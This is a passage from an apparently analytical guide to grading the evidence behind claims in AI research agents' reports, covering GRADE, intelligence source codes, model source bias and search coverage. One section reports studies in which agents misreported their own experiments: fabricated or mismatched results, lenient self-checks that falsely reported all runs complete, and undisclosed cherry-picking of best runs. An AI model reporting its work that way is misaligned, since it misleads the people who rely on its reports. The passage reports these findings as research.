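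The agent should do this check before grading rather than treat a failure as one more reason for rating down. Suppose the manager's report cites a trial for the claim about readmissions, but the trial measured only blood pressure. The trial is no evidence for that claim, and rating the claim "very low" because of it would suggest that some weak evidence exists. The agent should remove the citation and grade the claim on whatever evidence remains. If the source supports only part of the claim, for example because readmissions fell only among patients who used the device every day, the agent should narrow the claim before grading it.

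*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim should link to specific evidence, that the link should record how the evidence bears on the claim, and that contradictions should stay visible. It also argues that checking should take little effort, which matters because the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment seldom checked links.

### Four hard claims

**A revenue figure.** If Orrindale Health is a listed company, its audited annual report may give its 2025 revenue as $84 million. A revenue claim can hardly have better support, because nobody else has access to the books and a second source could only repeat the figure. The report is a single document from an interested party, so a rater who counted sources would underrate it.

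The main remaining risk is indirectness. The company's financial year may end in June, or the figure may cover a whole group of companies of which home monitoring is a small part. If the report matches the claim on these points, the claim deserves the top grade until the company restates its accounts. But the agent may have cited a different source. In the Haus Research audit, citations for questions about who runs a company had the lowest pass rate, 44.3%, although such facts are usually easy to look up.

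**A legal rule.** The third claim was that state law requires written consent before a hospital sends readings to an outside company. Suppose the law does require this but exempts disclosures made for a patient's treatment. Home monitoring is arguably part of treatment, so the claim may be wrong for this hospital. A rater can treat this as indirectness, but only after finding the exemption, which might be in another chapter of the code or in a court decision.

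Conflicting evidence also works differently in law. Reviewers pool conflicting trials and give the larger ones more weight, but averaging court decisions would make no sense. A lawyer instead asks which court has authority over the hospital, and one ruling from the state's highest court outweighs fifty from lower courts.

Suppose Orrindale advertises that its alert software never loses a reading, and publishes a machine-checked proof, written in a formal language that lets a program called a proof checker verify every step. This is very strong support, because anyone can run the checker again, and the vendor's motives don't affect whether one step follows from another. The proof looks poor on GRADE's criteria because it is a single unreplicated document from the vendor, but inconsistency, imprecision and publication bias don't apply to it.

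The remaining doubt is whether the formal statement means the same as the English sentence. The proof might cover only the readings that reach the server, not those lost on a patient's home internet connection. Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative. A rater should also check the proof's assumptions, which Lean can list, in case the author left a gap. If there is no gap, indirectness is nearly the only domain left to assess.

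An agent might forecast a 35% chance that Orrindale's revenue will exceed $100 million the following year, because 14 of 40 similar companies grew that fast in a year. The event hasn't happened, so no document can support the forecast the way the annual report supports the $84 million figure. A grade can cover only the reasons for the probability. Imprecision still applies, because 14 out of 40 gives a 95% interval from about 22% to 50%. So does indirectness, because the 40 companies may not be much like Orrindale.

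A forecast's probability is separate from the strength of the evidence behind it. The chance that a fair die shows a six is about 17%, and the evidence for that number is excellent. If an agent prints "low" beside a forecast, readers may confuse an unlikely event with a poorly supported estimate. A forecast should come with its probability, a date, a rule for deciding whether the event happened, and the agent's record on earlier forecasts, for which GRADE has no domain.

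### Claims from an agent's own experiments

When an agent runs an experiment, it produces the evidence for its claims and writes the only account of what it did. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested how far readers can rely on such accounts. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Nine AI agents attempted all 15 and submitted papers with their code and logs. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged each submission four times.

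None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper described work that the agent had not done (many had more than one problem). GPT-6 Astra failed the integrity check on 4 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents failed it on all 15.

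The figure of 114 partly reflects a strict rule that fails a paper if it fails a single item. But 104 papers would still have failed if the rule had required passing only 90% of the integrity items. The choice of judge also matters, particularly since GPT-6 Astra was one of the contestants and came first. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a rival company, judge 30 of the papers again. It passed 12, up from 6 with the original judge. It also ranked OpenAI's agents first, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. The exact failure rate is therefore uncertain, but most of the 30 papers failed with either judge.

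Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined what had gone wrong. People labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated this share at 81%. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only match in the files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

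Checking that a number appears somewhere in the files isn't enough, because that test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the result files. Of the 85 numbers this program certified, 78 were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the rest were traceable too. A label for an agent's own results should therefore distinguish between "traced to a run", "not traced" and "contradicted by the record".

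An agent's statement that it has checked its work is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to run four types of experiment at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

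A correctly traced result still comes from only one study, and GRADE's domains apply to it again. In 23 of the submissions, the agent had used test data while developing its method, which creates a risk of bias. Discarding runs is a form of publication bias. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier case study in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and said little or nothing about the selection. If 20 runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best will score about 1.9 points above the average by luck.

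It seems reasonable to grade such results low until someone else has rerun the code. But these were difficult, open-ended projects that took hours, and an agent adding up a spreadsheet column should fail much less often. The rule could be looser where a reader can repeat the calculation in a minute.

### Four adaptations

Several projects have already taken medical evidence grading into other fields, including Policy Atlas, a tool for policymakers from the British charity Nesta, and the coding-agent handbook. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (Bouzinier and Etin, 2026) proposes a scheme called GEM for findings in genetics papers. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted GRADE to a review of 2,289 studies on routing, the choice of which AI model, or which part of one, should handle each input.

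| Project | What it grades | What it kept | What it dropped | Test of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Atlas | Documents, then groups of similar policies | A ranking of study types | Most appraisal of how well researchers did each study | 90 human-labelled samples, for study type only |
| GEM | Single findings in a paper | Separate ratings for separate concerns | GRADE's levels and its rules for moving between them | Six papers, no agreement figure |
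| Routing review | Conclusions of the review | All five domains and four levels | Pooled effect sizes | The authors confirmed their own ratings |
| Coding-agent handbook | Pieces of evidence and narrow claims | The demand that evidence match the claim | The domains and the fixed steps | The author's own audit, no agreement figure |

Policy Atlas dropped its five-star rating. A language model now reads each title and abstract and picks an evidence category, and fixed rules turn the category into a score. Users see the category and the model's explanation, so they can dispute the judgement. The developers gave up some detail to keep this simple. For instance, randomized trials score the same as quasi-experiments, which compare groups without random assignment, although GRADE starts them two levels apart.

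The penalty for small samples applies only to causal studies. The developers point out that a small study of people's experience of social care may be what a policymaker needs, and they leave open whether rankings should differ by policy area. The test on 90 samples measured whether the model picked the right category, so it doesn't show whether a higher-scoring category is a better guide to what works.

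GEM defines its levels by what it would take for a curator to stop accepting a finding:

- Very high: the finding stands even if other evidence directly contradicts it, unless the opposing case is stronger.
- High: contradicting evidence of comparable strength is enough to call it into question.
- Medium: the finding needs corroboration from an independent source or a different type of evidence.
- Low: nobody should rely on it until someone replicates it independently.

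Separate ratings for matters such as sample size and replication inform the level, but no formula combines them. Bouzinier and Etin also keep what the finding says and whether it applies to a particular patient out of the rating, so a rigorous study that finds no effect can rate high. The software rejects any claim that lacks a page number or a short phrase from the source, which makes it much easier to check whether the citation supports the claim.

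GEM is still largely untested. The trial run covered 28 findings, and the researchers say it can't support any statement about whether raters agree. An AI assistant drafted nine of the findings, and a reviewer edited five. Most of the edits changed how the assistant had classified or rated a finding, and few changed the facts.

The routing review rated every comparison between types of method low or very low. Much of this is deserved, because studies chose their own baselines and 38% had a high risk of bias. However, Mai and colleagues give two different starting levels. Their methods section starts comparative claims at low, while their ratings table starts at high and subtracts a level for each serious concern.

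The choice of starting level affects at least one result, the claim that better quality is reported more often for methods that blend several components than for standard ones. This claim has two serious concerns, risk of bias and indirectness, so it ends at "low" from a high start and "very low" from a low one. Its grade in the table is "low". GRADE's starting levels have a rationale in medicine, but anyone who applies it to a new field has to pick new ones, usually without data. And if all the comparisons in a field get one of the two lowest grades, the grades show readers that the field's evidence is weak but do little to help them choose among its claims.

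The coding-agent handbook sorts evidence into four groups. Evidence is "strong" if it is a controlled comparison or similarly specific measurement of the claim itself, "directional" if it supports a mechanism or direction but not the size of an effect, and "corroborating" if it is a case report. The fourth group is for null or conflicting results and has no equivalent in GRADE's levels. It keeps unfavourable findings visible when a single grade would hide them.

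An audit of twelve doubtful items lowered the grades of six because their sources showed that a problem existed, or something close to that, but not that the proposed remedy worked. For example, a report of an agent deleting a database doesn't show that any particular safeguard would have stopped it. The author has released a random sample of 20 practices with the grades hidden so that others can grade them and measure agreement, but says nobody has done so yet.

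None of the four projects reports whether its better-graded claims hold up more often.

### Whether one scale can serve every claim

A manager with a long report would like a single scale, because it makes it possible to sort claims of different kinds and check the weakest first. GRADE's rules can't provide one, since they would mark down a proof for being a single document. But the levels and the rules for reaching them are separate matters. GEM's levels mention neither trials nor samples, so a different set of rules for each kind of claim could lead to the same four levels. The manager's claims might come out like this:

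| Claim | Level | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The software handles every reading that reaches the server (machine-checked proof) | Very high | A hidden assumption in the proof, or a fault in the proof checker |
| Orrindale's revenue was $84 million in 2025 (audited report) | High | A restatement of the accounts |
| The hospital needs written consent (statute with an exception for treatment) | Medium | A ruling that the exception covers home monitoring |
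| Home monitoring has an important benefit (six unblinded trials) | Medium | A large trial that counts readmissions in a way doctors can't influence |
| Patients over 80 benefit most (the agent's own analysis) | Low | A different result when someone else reruns the code |
| Revenue has a 35% chance of exceeding $100 million next year | None | No single outcome |

The last column is probably more useful than the level, because the manager can use it to see what to look for. It also shows why forecasts don't fit. If the agent gives a 35% chance that revenue will exceed $100 million and it does, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether the agent's probabilities are any good.

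The placements are also debatable. Bouzinier and Etin wrote their levels for single findings, but the treatment claim rests on six trials. Another rater might grade the consent rule "low" until a lawyer has read the exception.

The more serious problem is that the same word could stand for very different failure rates. Perhaps 98% of revenue claims marked "high" would hold up, but only 75% of treatment claims with the same mark. A manager who learned to trust "high" from checking company figures would then trust the medical claims too much. Measuring each grade's success rate takes about 250 test claims, so measuring it separately for five kinds of claim would take about 1,250. Until a developer has done this, an agent should print the kind of claim next to the grade, and readers should compare grades only within a kind.

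## Reliability of the source

The manager's report cites a medical journal, a trade-news site and a law firm, and the manager may reasonably ask the agent whether these sources are trustworthy. Source reliability is the degree to which a source's record and methods give reason to trust what it publishes, whereas credibility applies to a single statement. The two can differ, since a good newspaper sometimes prints a wrong figure and a gossip site is sometimes the first to report a true story.

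### The intelligence services' two-part code

Intelligence officers need to record both judgements, because a trusted informant may pass on a story that contradicts everything else they know. British naval intelligence developed a two-part code for this during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer gives each incoming report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The US Army used these labels in the 1970s:

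| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtfully true |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

The grades F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement, as with a new informant. They are not the worst grades on their scales. A research agent constantly encounters new sources, and if it scores them out of 100, an unknown website can easily get the same low score as one with a long record of errors.

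The Army's manual told officers to rate a source's reliability with a letter and the information's accuracy with a number, and to judge the two separately, but they rarely seem to have done so. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes Baker, McKendry and Mace's study of an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Of the ratings, 87% paired a letter with the number of the same rank, such as A with 1, and 74% were B2. In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared officers' ratings with their instructors' answers. The officers' numbers differed from the instructors' about half of the time, and their letters much less often. A flow chart of simple questions did not help.

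Samet asked 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course what the ratings meant to them. In one task, two reports named different camps as the target of an attack, and one report had the better letter while the other had the better number. The captains believed the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. All but two said they would choose the number if they could know only one rating.

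They also estimated how likely a report was to be true for each combination. They gave an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) 0.38 on average, and a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) about 0.75. One step down the number scale lowered the estimate by about 0.15, compared with 0.07 for one step down the letter scale.

The captains mostly agreed on the order of the combinations but not on what each letter meant. The probabilities they gave ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 for "usually reliable" with no number attached, and from 0.40 to 0.80 for "fairly reliable". So one captain could give a "fairly reliable" source a higher probability than another gave a "usually reliable" one. Samet had already excluded 12 people whose answers were incoherent, so ordinary users may disagree more.

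In another task, Samet gave the captains one half of a rating and asked how likely each value of the other half was. Ten treated the two as unrelated, in line with the manual. The other 27 expected them to match, so that a C source would most often come with a 3. The 27 were probably right, because if reliability means how often a source's reports turn out to be true, a reliable source's reports should get better numbers on average.

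Judging the two separately is still useful because it avoids counting the source twice. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, the source's record multiplies the odds by 4, and everything else the officer knows multiplies them by 2. The odds are then 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the officer has already allowed for the source when choosing the number, and the reader then adjusts for the letter, the factor of 4 is counted twice and the odds become 32 to 1, or 97%.

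*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes a formal procedure that could prevent this. Credibility is the main rating, as it was for Samet's captains, and the rater then updates it using the source's reliability. An agent could do the same by grading the evidence without seeing the publisher's name and then adjusting the grade once for the source.

### Four ways to rate a source

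An agent can rate a source by the type of publisher, by looking it up on a curated list, by checking how its earlier claims turned out, or by reading how the author got the information. These methods can disagree about the same page. Suppose a university runs a trial of home monitoring and finds fewer readmissions, but only among patients who used the device every day. The agent finds three pages about it:

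- The university's press release announces that home monitoring keeps patients out of hospital.
- A national newspaper rewrites the press release and gets the number of patients wrong.
- A hospital statistician's blog post links to the trial and points out that only daily users benefited.

| Method | Press release | Newspaper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publisher | High | Medium | Low |
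| Curated list | Not listed | High | Not listed |
| Track record | Unknown | Good, mostly on politics | Too short to judge |
| Disclosed methods | Medium | Low | High |

The blog post is the most accurate of the three, but only the last method ranks it first.

Grading a source by its type of publisher takes little work, because an agent can often tell the type from the web address. But a university's website may contain doctoral theses, students' home pages and press releases, which are written to attract attention. The method also doesn't account for who is speaking. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would rank *Pravda* higher.

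People who compile curated lists of sources can look at what an outlet does, but they usually rate the whole outlet. The BMJ would be near the top of any list of medical journals, and the prayer trial in its Christmas issue would share that rating. Lists also cover only a small part of the web and probably omit the trade-news site that reported Orrindale's revenue.

A source's **track record** is closest to what the letter in the intelligence code is supposed to mean, but measuring it takes many checked claims. Even if 30 checked claims are all correct, the source's true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. People also tend to check the easy claims. A trade-news site may always be right about who has a new job, which anyone can confirm, but often wrong about the revenue of private companies, which hardly anyone can confirm. An outlet's good record may also stop predicting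 its accuracy once it changes owner or dismisses its fact-checkers.

Rating a source by whether it discloses its methods can reward fabrication, because someone who invents a trial can also invent a methods section, and a language model can write a convincing one in seconds. It can also be too harsh. A state's register of licensed hospitals may not explain how officials compile it, but it is still the best place to check whether a hospital has a licence. When a page does disclose its evidence, the agent often no longer needs to rate the page. If a statistician's page links to a trial, for example, the agent can read and cite the trial instead.

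### Subject and interests

A source's reliability depends on the subject, so even a good method won't give it one fixed rating. A cardiology journal is a good source on heart failure but a poor one on privacy law. Reliability also depends on what the source has to gain, for example when a company makes statements about itself.

The table gives invented figures for three statements by Orrindale. The weight of a statement depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the second column divided by the third. The last column assumes the reader starts at even odds.

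| Statement | Chance of making it if true | Chance of making it if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $84 million (audited accounts) | 99% | 1% | 99 | 99% |
| Our service reduces readmissions (sales page) | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Our device misses some alarms (safety notice) | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 98% |

The sales page is almost worthless as evidence, because a company whose service didn't work would probably make the same claim. The accounts are much better evidence, because false accounts can lead to prosecution. The safety notice is also much better evidence, because it goes against the company's interest.

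The agent should rate a source separately for each kind of statement, because a single rating for "Orrindale" would average over them and mislead the reader about at least one. It should also look for less obvious interests. For example, a law firm that sells compliance advice has some reason to make the consent rule sound strict.

### How language models weigh sources

An agent's language model may favour some sources without being asked to rate them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred certain outlets, and these preferences were similar across models.

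A later experiment used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article about each. Swapping the outlet names among the articles noticeably changed the models' choices, and they chose right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

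A model can reasonably prefer some outlets to others, since an outlet's name is evidence about the quality of its work. But if the name also changes how the model judges the content, an agent's ratings for source and evidence will tend to match, as they did in the officers' B2 ratings. Hiding the name while the model appraises the evidence should help, although the text may still reveal who published it.

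Khan and colleagues found that the models took the subject into account, choosing papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision. The models were worse at recognising the same source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name but 53% under its social media handle. The models seem to respond partly to how a name looks, and Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this.

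Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources to remove the effect of real reputations. They gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and attributed each table to a different source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's appeared once, all 13 models preferred the user's version. Putting two users' names on a single table had a much smaller effect, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Asking them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility removed nearly 80% of the effect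 of repetition in one small model. This weakness matters for research agents because they often collect several copies of the same article.

A model's rating of a source can also differ from how it uses that source. Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour when the tables disagreed. The answers and behaviour clearly matched in 139 of 195 comparisons and clearly conflicted in 38. A developer who gets sensible ratings from a model therefore can't assume that the model will follow them when reading.

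Agreement with human experts is an incomplete test of how well a model judges sources. Khan and colleagues describe earlier work by Yang and Menczer, who had models score the credibility of outlets one at a time and without context. A model could match experts' scores on this task and still believe whichever claim it had read twice. Models' judgements can also differ from those of ordinary people. Schuster and colleagues cite research in which people found men more credible than women, but most of the models they tested leaned slightly towards women.

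We know less about how models weigh credibility against relevance or style. Earlier studies cited by Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer text that is more relevant to the question or was written by a language model. But Schuster's team used plain tables to rule out effects of style, and the paired stories in Khan and colleagues' first experiment had the same content. Neither test resembles a search in which a polished sales page answers the manager's exact question and a dry trial report answers it only partly.

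The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and Schuster and colleagues didn't let theirs reason before answering. Current agents may weigh sources better. But Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models than in smaller ones, so size alone may not solve the problem.

### When the agent cannot appraise the evidence

Sometimes an agent can see who made a claim but not the evidence for it. The trade-news site may attribute Orrindale's revenue to an unnamed person, or the trial may be behind a paywall. A source's good track record makes its claims more likely to be true, and people rely on doctors and reference books without checking the evidence, so a source label might seem enough in these cases.

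Readers may mistake the source's reliability label for a judgement of the claim itself. When Samet's captains had both a letter and a number, changing the letter from A to E lowered their estimate by 0.28 on average. When they had only the letter, their estimate fell from 0.86 to 0.18. The larger drop is partly sensible, because the source should count for more when there is no other information. But the letter describes the source's usual performance, and the claim may not be typical of that source.

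Suppose a source is right nine times out of ten on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct, and it reports something that had only a 5% chance of being true. The odds were 1 to 19, and the report multiplies them by 9, which gives 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. The captains' average of 0.38 for A5 was close to this. So a claim from a very good source can still be more likely false than true, and a label that read only "completely reliable source" would not show this.

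In other cases the agent could have assessed the evidence but didn't. The law firm's page names a statute that the agent can open. If a good rating for the law firm is enough, the agent has no reason to look further and may miss the exemption for treatment.

When evidence really cannot be obtained, the intelligence code's B6 rating is suitable. It means that the source is usually reliable but the officer cannot judge whether the information is true. An agent could say this in words: "This site is usually accurate about company news. It attributes the figure to an unnamed person, and we have not seen the accounts." The manager could accept that for a rough idea of Orrindale's size, but should ask for the accounts before signing a five-year contract.

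## Coverage of the search

Coverage is how much of the relevant evidence the search found and the agent read. An agent can correctly appraise every source it reads and still give a claim the wrong grade because it missed other evidence. For example, the rating of the home-monitoring claim is based on six trials. If the agent never opened five other relevant trials, its rating reflects only the six it read and may be wrong for the evidence as a whole.

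GRADE has no domain for search coverage, because its raters usually start from a systematic review whose authors have already searched several databases. Its publication bias domain covers unpublished studies, but a shallow search can bias the evidence in the same way by missing published ones. If favourable trials get more attention online and so rank higher, an agent that opens only the top results will see mostly favourable trials, even though the others are also easy to find online.

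How much coverage matters depends on the claim. For Orrindale's revenue, the audited accounts are enough, so missing fifty news articles doesn't matter. For the consent rule, an agent could find 99 relevant pages and miss the one that contains the exemption. A coverage percentage is most meaningful for the treatment claim, where many similar studies each add a little evidence.

### When a search finds nothing

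Suppose the manager reads in the report that "there is no evidence that home monitoring reduces deaths". The agent may have found no trials that counted deaths. It may have found large trials with a relative risk of 1.00 and an interval from 0.97 to 1.03, which is good evidence that monitoring makes little difference. Or it may have found two small trials with an interval from 0.60 to 1.35, which is too wide to show whether monitoring reduces deaths. The agent should word these three results differently, because only the second gives the manager a reason to think that monitoring doesn't prevent deaths.

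*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of agents on tasks that need complete lists, describes a related problem. An agent has to distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist", and nothing on the web signals that a search is complete.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that no trial exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose the odds are even that a trial measuring deaths exists. If the search would find such a trial 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers the odds to 0.6 to 1, which is still a 38% chance that the trial exists. If the search would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

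### What an agent can record

An agent can state what it did as fact. For example:

> I searched PubMed and Semantic Scholar on 3 December 2026 with 14 queries, all in English. I read 38 abstracts and 11 full papers from the 412 results. Four papers were behind paywalls and one file would not open.

The software that runs the searches should write this note from its log, because Lee and colleagues found that agents often check their own work too leniently.

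Systematic reviewers already have a reporting standard for searches, called PRISMA-S. *Effectiveness of Generative AI–Enabled Teaching for Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Education*, a protocol that follows it, names six databases and the years the search will cover. It sets no language limits and commits the reviewers to checking reference lists by hand.

Some commercial tools make such a record hard to produce. Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, screens only the 500 papers it rates most relevant to a question. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching* (Lau and Golder, 2025) found this selection step less transparent and less reproducible than an ordinary database search. In *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*, Booth adds that agentic tools skip unreadable PDFs and reports published outside journals, and that the free version of one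 such tool, Consensus, includes at most 50 studies.

Even with a perfect log, the agent can only estimate its coverage, because it doesn't know how many relevant trials exist. Reading 38 of 412 results isn't 9% coverage, since most of the results may be irrelevant and some relevant trials may not be among them.

### Estimating what a search missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, also works for literature searches. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

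Suppose one search finds 40 relevant items and a second, separate search finds 30, with 20 in common. The second search found 20 of the first search's 40, so it seems to catch about half of what exists. If 30 is half, the total is 60:

N = (first search × second search) / overlap = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The two searches found 50 different items between them (40 + 30 − 20), so they missed about 10, and coverage is about 83%.

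The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend a correction for small samples and give a formula for the variance. If one search finds 40 items, the other finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 50 to 70, so the searches may have missed anywhere from 0 to 20 items. Spoor and colleagues' own estimate was much more precise. They searched ten years of the journal *Diabetic Medicine* for randomized trials, once through Medline and once by hand, and estimated that the two searches together had missed 2 articles out of 160, with an interval from 0 to 6.

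The method assumes that the second search is no more likely to find items the first search found than items it missed. Two searches of the same index break this assumption. Suppose 100 relevant trials exist but the index contains only 60 of them. Searches that find 40 and 30 trials, with 20 in common, give an estimate of 60, which is correct for the index. The agent would report 83% coverage (50 of 60) when it had found only 50 of the 100 trials.

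An agent that searches several tools can overestimate its coverage, because the tools may share an index. Booth points out that Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all depend heavily on Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers, and asks what searching all three adds. A single index can have large gaps. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* checked 2,014 trials that systematic reviews had included and found only 72% of them in Medline.

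Using separate indexes helps but doesn't solve the problem, because some trials are easy to find in any index. Suppose 30 of the 100 trials are famous and each search finds 90% of them, but only 10% of the other 70. Each search then finds 34 trials, 25 of them in common, so together they find 43. The formula estimates a total of 46, so the agent would conclude that it had missed about 3 trials when it had missed 57.

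Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one search covers English papers and the other Chinese, for example, they will have few in common. But agents tend to repeat similar queries on similar indexes, so they will usually underestimate what they missed. It is therefore safer to read the first example as "at least 10 more items probably exist" than as "10 are missing".

More elaborate models allow for dependence, but their estimates differ. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a comparison by Rücker and colleagues on two reviews. For the first, a hand-selected model estimated 82 missing articles, and an automated method estimated 127 from the same data.

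A related estimate needs only one source, sampled many times. In a task from *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent had to estimate how many different documents a collection held. It first assumed 100, then drew 450 times and saw 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. When nearly everything turns up only once, most of the collection is still unseen. The Chao1 formula uses these counts to estimate the total as 391 + 336² / (2 × 51), or about 1,498. The agent's counts for the whole task ended up much closer to the truth than before.

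### Independent sources and copies

Counting items also overstates the evidence when some are copies of others. Suppose each of five independent sources triples the odds of a claim. Together they raise even odds to 243 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), a probability of 99.6%. If four of the sources copied the fifth, the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Many real sources fall in between. Two newspapers may interview the same official but check different details. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for how many independent sources k related ones are worth, if their errors follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ (rho):

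k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones, so they raise even odds to only about 6 to 1. As the number of sources grows, the equivalent number of independent sources approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.5 even a thousand sources count as fewer than two independent ones.

An agent should find out which reports are copies rather than treat everything from one publisher as a single report. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction to count each source once on four language models, using puzzles in which two sources gave three reports each and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how closely the reports from one source were related, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly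 and gave worse answers because they ignored good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the errors were independent, but it did better when the reports were copies.

The clearest sign of copying is a shared mistake. Any two accurate articles will give Orrindale's revenue as $84 million, but two that misspell the finance director's name in the same way probably have a common origin. Long runs of identical words are nearly as strong a sign, and a program can find them with little computation. The agent can also compare quotations, follow links back to a press release, and use the dates to see which article came first.

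Comparing trial registration numbers can help identify papers that report the same trial, because one trial often produces several papers. In a review of breast reconstruction that Lau and Golder examined, 41 publications came from 35 studies. Booth warns that search tools that merge records from several sources may also count the same paper twice.

These checks work less well when someone has used a language model to reword a press release. The agent then has to ask where the writer could have got a figure. If it can't tell, it should say so: "Five articles give this figure, and we could trace only one of them to the company's accounts."

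Another language model's opinion may not be an independent source either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found, in more than ten million trials with twelve models, that models were more easily persuaded by wrong answers they were already inclined to give. Two models trained on similar text may well share such inclinations, and one could then confirm the other's mistake.

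### How much AI search tools find

A review team first searches for papers and then screens them against the review's criteria. A tool can be excellent at screening and still have poor coverage, because it can't select a paper that the search didn't return. If the search finds 50% of the relevant studies and screening keeps 97% of those, the review includes only 48.5% of the relevant studies.

Lau and Golder examined these stages separately. In February and March 2025, they gave Elicit the questions from four completed reviews and checked what happened to each publication the original reviewers had included.

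| Review | Included originally | Search missed | Screening rejected | Kept | Eligible extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 31 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 27 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 195 | 91 | 34 | 70 | 11 |

Elicit's search found 104 of the 195 publications (53%), and its screening kept 70 of those (67%). Of the 91 publications that the search missed, 76 were in the Semantic Scholar index but evidently didn't rank among the 500 papers Elicit selected.

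Lau and Golder put Elicit's average sensitivity, the share of eligible studies it found, at 39.5% with the extras counted, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Both figures are probably too high, because they leave out eligible studies that neither search found. For breast reconstruction, the original reviewers found 41 publications and Elicit found 16, with 12 in common. Capture-recapture uses that overlap to estimate a total of about 55, ten more than the two searches found together. On that estimate, the original search found about 75% of the eligible publications, not the reported 91%, but the estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small.

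Other tests of early tools gave similar results. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, Elicit found 26 of the 106 studies in four reviews on glaucoma. It found half of the studies in one review but only 2 of 32 in another. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* reports that ChatGPT's research agent found 11 of 23 relevant papers on dental implants. The agent took 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

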